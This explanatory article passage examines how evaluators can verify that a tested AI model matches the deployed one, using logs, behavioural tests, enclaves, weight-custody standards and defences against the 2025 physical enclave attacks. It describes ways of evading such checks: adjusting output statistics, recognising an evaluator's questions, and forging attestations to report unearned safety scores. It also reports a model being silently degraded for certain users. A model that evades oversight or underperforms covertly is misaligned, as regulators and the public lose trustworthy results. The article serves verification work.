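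A user who got a proof with every answer wouldn't need a log, because a missing proof would be obvious. But no developer is likely to offer this at 50 times the computing cost. A developer could instead sign every answer and prove only those that users or evaluators later challenged. Solberg estimates a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 300 proofs would cost about $19. The challengers would choose the sample, so the developer couldn't steer them away from particular answers. Proofs for larger models would cost more, and answers that nobody challenged would remain unproved.

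### Judging by behaviour

An evaluator can also check for a swapped model without the developer's help, by sending prompts to the public service and comparing its answers with the tested model's. For a closed model, the evaluator could collect the reference answers during the enclave test. The developer could read any prompts sent to the public service, so the evaluator would need to use ones it didn't mind revealing.

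This works well for large differences. Moonshot, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, compared how outside companies' versions of the model used tools with how the reference version did. Karvonen and colleagues report that some were only 61 to 72 percent similar.

Small differences take many more questions to detect. Suppose the tested model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests and the public one refuses 97 percent. An evaluator needs about 3,800 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. More sophisticated tests compare the wording of the answers, or how highly a reference copy of the model ranks each token the service chose. One test of the second kind draws about 100 reference answers per prompt and still couldn't reliably distinguish a model compressed to eight bits from the original.

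A dishonest developer can also adjust a model's output statistics to hide a change. Karvonen and colleagues tried this against a test that measures how surprising a service's tokens are to the reference model. They compressed a model, then changed its temperature until the average surprise returned to normal. The test did little better than chance at detecting the change, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected it.

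An evaluator also can't detect a change that its questions never trigger. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses an example. In the system card it published for its Fable model in June, Anthropic disclosed that it would silently degrade the model's performance if a classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models. An evaluator who asked only about chemistry and cyberattacks would have had no reason to notice. Behavioural tests don't require the developer's log, but they are reliable only if the developer doesn't recognise the evaluator or its questions.

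### Did anything else run?

A 2026 prototype called the auditor in a box deals with a broader version of the log problem. It runs an open-source language model inside an enclave. As in the 2024 trial, both parties approve the computation before sending in their data. The plan they approve specifies the inputs, the code and prompts to run, and the output to release. The prototype has run example plans in a real enclave, but the paper describing it doesn't report any checks of a developer's deployed model.

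Suppose a plan takes 300 answers from a developer's log, compares them with the tested weights and releases one bit showing whether they all match. This limit protects the developer even if the plan has a bug or the auditor has hidden a trick in it, because one bit is too little to hold a user's conversation or a layer of weights. A weekly check would release at most 52 bits a year, about as much as six letters of text. One bit can still reveal sensitive information, such as whether the developer uses a particular training method, so the developer has to read the plan before signing it.

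A bare "no" could also be a false alarm, and it doesn't show what went wrong. The proposed remedy is an appeals process, in which the developer gets some time to submit evidence for the box to examine. A public ledger would record failed appeals, so people could see if a developer kept trying different explanations until one worked. Each appeal reveals a little more information, but the parties can limit that too.

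The enclave can show that the agreed check ran on the data it received, but not that the data was complete or that the developer ran nothing else on other machines. For example, a developer could pass the weekly check on its main service while a different model answered its largest customers. The claim that the check ran is called a positive commitment, and the claims about missing data and other machines are called negative commitments.

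That is why they want a human auditor with access to the developer's data and part of its code. The auditor would work out which questions are worth asking, turn them into automatic checks, and return periodically to look for new questions and confirm that the checks were still connected to the real production system. Without these visits, the developer could move its customers to a new system and leave the box checking the old one, and the box would keep reporting "yes" every week.

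The evaluator then has to trust the auditor to be thorough and the developer to show everything. A developer who knew the date of the next visit could reconnect the checks just before it, so surprise visits would help. An auditor who sees only part of the code could also miss a second service, and physical measurements might help with that. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that estimate what a data centre is doing from signals such as its power consumption. They might reveal a large undeclared workload, but they are too coarse to detect a developer answering 1 percent of its users with a different model.

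## Who holds the machine: weight release and physical attacks

Any check the parties agree on runs on a machine that its owner can open. A cloud company hosted the machine in the 2024 trial, and the developer hosted it in the Gemini test. An evaluator could also host it, but the developer would first have to send its weights to a building it doesn't control.

### Releasing weights to someone else's machine

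In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside enclaves, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this step. OPAQUE wrote it for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own hardware, for instance in a cloud that has to stay within one country. A contract can forbid such a customer from copying the weights, but the developer has had no technical means of enforcing it (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). An evaluator who hosts a test is in much the same position as this customer.

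The weights travel encrypted. With them goes the manifest, a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. The developer signs it, and so does a custodian, who runs the service that holds the decryption key. The conditions include a list of measurements of approved software and the kinds of hardware evidence that the host's machine must supply. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the release decision in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. It works roughly like this:

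1. The software on the host's machine asks the key service for a nonce.
2. The machine returns an attestation that covers the nonce, the software's measurement and a new public key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU has to supply evidence too.
3. The key service checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and looks for the measurement on the approved list.
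4. If everything is in order, the service encrypts the model's key with the public key from the attestation, so a host gains nothing by forwarding a report from somebody else's enclave.

Suppose an evaluator adds ten harmless lines to the approved software so that it can record activations. The measurement changes completely, so the service does not release the key. The service cannot detect that the change was small or well meant. The evaluator would have to ask the developer and the custodian to approve the new version, which gives the developer a veto over the evaluator's tools. A security update also changes the measurement and requires new approval.

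OPAQUE's public demonstration shows this refusal. It requests the key twice, first with the approved measurement and then with a different one. The first request succeeds, and the second fails with the message "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The key service must also be set up beforehand to apply a specific manifest. Otherwise a thief could write a manifest approving their own software and sign it with their own keys, and the signatures would be valid.

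The demonstration did not use an enclave. One ordinary Python program acts as both the key service and the host, the attestations are synthetic, and the key is a placeholder that unlocks nothing. The standard's 91 automated tests also use made-up certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The demonstration and tests show that the rules work as written, but they don't test whether a real chip would keep the key secret. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud.

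### Permission that expires

The host's permission to use the weights also expires unless the software renews it at agreed intervals. If a renewal fails, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory. This lets a developer withdraw a model after someone finds a flaw in the chip or the software.

Short-lived permissions also let whoever runs the key service end an evaluator's test remotely. If a test takes 20 hours and each permission lasts one hour, the evaluator needs 19 renewals, and any of them can be refused. A developer that runs the key service and can guess that the test is going badly can therefore stop it without touching the evaluator's machine. A single 20-hour permission would avoid this, but then the developer couldn't withdraw the weights if it learned of a flaw in the second hour. A compromise would be to require the developer's consent for the first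 release and let any two of the developer, the evaluator and the custodian approve each renewal.

Expiry also depends on the enclave behaving as expected. Siddique, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, notes that the software needs a suitable source of time, since a host that controlled the clock could slow it down to extend the permission. Siddique also warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from the machine's memory. And wiping the key doesn't help if the host has already copied it.

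The manifest identifies the weights, so it could also link the tested model to the deployed one if the developer used the same scheme for its public service and let outsiders see the identifier. The Gemini test lacked this link.

The main difficulty is that the key service has to rely on the attestation. According to Pogorelec, a valid signature looks the same whether it came from an authorised key or from one an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

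### The attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of university researchers published three enclave attacks that required physical access to a server's memory. One group, from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities, produced Battering RAM. The other, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue, produced WireTap and then TEE.fail.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
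| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Type of memory | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 | DDR5 (current) |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Effect on attestation | Broke AMD's attestation | Obtained an Intel attestation key | Obtained Intel attestation keys |

Until then, people who relied on enclaves could argue that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. They built their own from second-hand parts and say that a hobbyist could do the same. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives a similarly low cost for the team's earlier attack.

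For model testing, the theft of attestation keys matters most. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign a report about any software on any processor, whether or not an enclave was running. They also ran unprotected work on a GPU while passing NVIDIA's attestation. On AMD's newest processors they didn't obtain the attestation key, but they did extract signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. TEE.fail affects both TDX, which the Gemini test used, and SEV-SNP, which the 2024 trial used.

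KU Leuven says that someone with access to the server's motherboard can carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise their products will resist physical attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan any mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, including its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and Xeon 6, and leaves its earlier position unchanged. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

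SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that Intel also responded to Battering RAM by pointing to an additional memory encryption feature on some of its processors and urging customers to guard their machines. Four weeks later, TEE.fail defeated TDX, which uses that feature, so only the advice to guard the machines still holds.

The replies accurately describe what the companies had promised, since AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP already excluded such attacks. But Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access, and many customers did buy them for that reason. Chuang and colleagues found that some applications built specifically to avoid trusting the operator were running on chips whose makers assume the operator is trustworthy. The usual claim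 that an operator can't read an enclave is therefore true only if the operator doesn't open the machine.

A software update can't repair this. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing chips, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that a real fix needs new hardware. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but the designers of the server version gave up some of that protection so that an enclave could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Large models need the extra memory, which rules out returning to the old design. Chuang and colleagues say that combining the older protection with the larger memory needs more research.

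AMD has partly addressed BadRAM, a related 2024 attack that needed $10 of equipment. AMD's firmware now checks for one type of memory tampering at startup and reports the check in the attestation, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology. Battering RAM later got past these startup checks.

Locking the server room wouldn't stop every theft of this kind either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret the chip uses to derive its attestation keys.

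### What each host could gain

The consequences of a broken enclave depend on who is holding it.

| Host | Already has | Could gain | Can the other side recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The test | The weights | No, the developer can't recall a copy |
| Developer | The weights | The test, or a false attestation | The evaluator can write new questions, but may never learn that the result was false |
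| Outside cloud company | Neither | Both secrets, or a false attestation | Depends on what it took and whom it gave it to |

An evaluator that had extracted an attestation key from one of its own servers could falsely tell the developer's key service that the approved software was running in a genuine enclave. The claim would pass every check on the service's list, so the service would release the model's key, and the evaluator could decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. A limit of one gigabyte a day on data leaving the enclave would not slow this down, because the weights would never have been in an enclave. The evaluator would have used less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

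A respected testing institute is unlikely to extract a model's weights as a matter of policy, but the developer has to worry about everyone who can get into its server room, including a dishonest employee and the agents of a foreign government. LLaMA's weights leaked even though Meta had approved the recipients.

An evaluator that hosts the machine can unplug the network cable, apart from any connection the key service needs. Secret questions then stay in the building even if the developer's software contains an old logging command, and the evaluator doesn't have to trust the chip maker for that protection. But the developer then has to rely on attestation to know that the result is genuine, since a host that can forge an attestation report can also attach it to a score the model never earned.

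A developer who hosts the test can't steal its own weights, so attestation mostly protects the evaluator. With an extracted key, the developer could read the evaluator's 500 questions, run a more cautious model, and return a score with a valid signature. The server is in the developer's building and its engineers may open it at any time, so the developer wouldn't have to break in or bribe anyone. Google was developer, host and verifier at once, so it could have deceived AVERI without opening the server.

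A false result could do more harm than a leaked test. If a regulator relied on the result to allow the release of a dangerous model, the public would suffer the harm, and the evaluator and regulator might have no reason to recheck it.

An outside cloud company starts with neither secret and has less reason to want either. But it holds both while the test runs, so it reduces the two risks only if it favors neither side. The large cloud companies aren't obviously neutral. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three also compete in AI, and a leading developer may be one of their largest customers, while an evaluator is a tiny one.

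Even if a cloud company is neutral, some of its employees may not be. KU Leuven's researchers mention maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of physical access to a server, and SecurityWeek's report adds the police and anyone who handles memory modules during manufacture or shipping. One technician with a €50 device is probably a greater risk to a developer than a decision by the cloud company's board.

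### Checking where the machine is

A neutral host with honest staff may still not be enough, because the stolen key doesn't have to come from the host's machine. Someone could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use it to impersonate an enclave in a well-guarded data centre. The attestation would look the same because, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, Intel's and AMD's reports identify a genuine chip and the state of the enclave but not the machine's location. The paper proposes adding evidence that the machine is in a data centre where physical attacks are much harder. *TEE Anchor* takes a similar approach, with organisations vouching for particular machines.

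Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which users keep a list of individual processors that they know are in secure places. A key service would refuse all other processors, so a key from a second-hand server would be useless. The thief would have to get past the guards to take the key of a listed processor. Several blockchain services have begun to use location checks or lists of this kind.

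These checks work well with an outside host. They do little for an evaluator when the developer is the host, because an accurate report that the server is in the developer's data centre only confirms that the developer's staff can reach it. Likewise, proof that the weights are in the evaluator's building does little to reassure the developer. Someone also has to compile the list of trusted machines. If a cloud company does it, the parties are relying on that company again, though now on its guards and records rather than on the belief that nobody can read the memory.

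### Seals, inspections and shared keys

If one party has to hold the machine, the other can try to make sure that nobody opens it. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports discussion of enclosures that prevent physical attacks or, failing that, detect and record them. Such a record would provide evidence of a Battering RAM attack, which otherwise leaves no trace. At the workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the AI hardware itself.

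A broken seal helps the evaluator more than the developer. If the developer hosts a test and an inspector later finds that someone opened the server on the second day, the evaluator can throw out the score, write new questions and tell the regulator. If the evaluator hosts the test, the developer learns only that its weights may already have been stolen. To protect weights, the enclosure has to react at once, for example by cutting the power and erasing the key when someone opens it. That makes accidents more disruptive, since a technician replacing a faulty fan could end a test that had been running for a week.

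Somebody also has to inspect the hardware before sealing it, or the seal may protect a device that an attacker installed at the factory. An engineer can look for unexpected parts on a circuit board but would struggle to find a deliberate weakness inside a processor. Because the inspector's loyalties also matter, a developer could send its own engineers to examine an evaluator's server before releasing the weights. An evaluator could likewise inspect a developer's server, although an evaluator with twenty staff may have nobody who knows how.

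Joint custody means that neither side can act alone. The Weight Custody Manifest applies this to the rules, which the developer and the custodian both have to sign. The parties could apply it to the decryption key too. One way is to choose a random string $K_1$ and compute a second string $K_2$ so that

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2,$$

where $\oplus$ gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. For example, if the key $K$ is 1011 and $K_1$ is 0110, then $K_2$ is 1101. Someone who knows only one of the two strings knows nothing about the key. If the developer held $K_1$ and an independent custodian held $K_2$, a hacker who took over one key service still couldn't unlock the weights.

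Splitting the key makes a careless or dishonest release less likely, but it protects the key only until release. The enclave has to combine the two halves to decrypt the model, and from then on the host could extract the whole key by physically attacking that one machine. A forged attestation might also fool both key services, since they would be checking the same signature.

Joint custody of the server would help with that. The two sides could put it in a cage with two locks and open it only when both are present. The cage could be in the developer's building or anywhere else, so the parties wouldn't need to agree on a neutral company. But somebody would have to watch the cage, or the cameras trained on it, throughout an evaluation that might last 20 business days, because an attacker with enough time might get in without using the door. The parties could probably manage this for a pilot.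 For routine tests of every new model, an outside data centre with a list of approved processors looks cheaper and only a little less safe.

### The argument about auditable hardware

All these measures depend on the chip having been sound when it arrived. In the June 2026 post on enclaves, Gloria Z argues that hardware auditability is the biggest problem. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

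Outsiders can check a program with a reproducible build, but they have no comparable way to check a processor, because the manufacturer keeps its design, supply chain and production largely to itself. An enclave therefore shifts trust to the chip maker rather than removing the need for it. Letting an auditor inspect the factory would shift that trust to the auditor.

*AMD SEV-SNP* illustrates how much a user takes on faith. The user trusts that AMD built no back door into the silicon and keeps its root keys safe, that the firmware on the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaws, and that AMD's certificate service issues authentic certificates.

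Gloria Z finds the origin of the keys hardest to accept. Seals, guards and cages wouldn't stop a forger inside the manufacturer, who wouldn't need to open a server. A list of approved processors might not help either if the manufacturer had kept copies of the processors' keys.

How much this matters depends on the adversary. Gloria Z is mainly concerned with treaties between states, where a government might pressure a domestic chip maker, and considers it probably unacceptable to rely only on manufacturers from one country. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all based in the United States. In an ordinary test of a commercial model, the developer would find it much easier to extract a key from one of its own servers than to persuade Intel to risk its reputation for a better score. For this kind of test, the attacks of 2025 seem more urgent than the secrecy of chip design.

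Open designs wouldn't have prevented those attacks, either. The chip makers had said publicly that their chips didn't protect against this kind of physical access, but customers used the chips as if they did. Auditable hardware would let outsiders find a weakness sooner, but the manufacturer would still have to decide that removing it was worth losing some speed or memory.

Some open hardware already exists. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, projects that publish designs for security chips, and notes that some commercial products, including Chromebooks, use such designs. These are small components, much simpler than a whole server processor, but they could take over holding keys. A technique called a physically unclonable function could also derive a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences between chips, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to install a secret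 that it might copy.

Gloria Z nonetheless favours using enclaves, partly for commercial reasons and partly for privacy. Companies already want private AI services and pay to make them secure, so a regulator could add its requirements to existing equipment instead of persuading companies to install something that earns them nothing. Software in an enclave can also apply safety filters and record how people use a model without letting the operator read their conversations, whereas oversight without enclaves may mean mass surveillance.

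The post also treats the long list of known attacks as less damning than it looks, because complex systems always have flaws and researchers can keep finding and fixing them, perhaps faster now that AI can help. Gloria Z expects hardware to follow the path of operating systems and cryptography, where parties who distrusted each other came to share open components because they all depended on them.

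The post acknowledges a weakness in the commercial argument. A company that sells private inference needs to reassure its customers but gains little from defending against a government or a determined insider. Commercial demand may therefore fund better software and clearer audits but not new memory encryption. In the hardest cases, where a well-resourced adversary controls the whole data centre, *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation from inside is probably insufficient on its own and that measurements from outside would be harder to manipulate.

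An evaluator is better off with a flawed enclave on the developer's premises than with an ordinary test, because the developer would have to deliberately attack its own hardware to read the questions. But a developer that sends its weights to the evaluator takes on a new risk, because even a good enclave would be in someone else's building.
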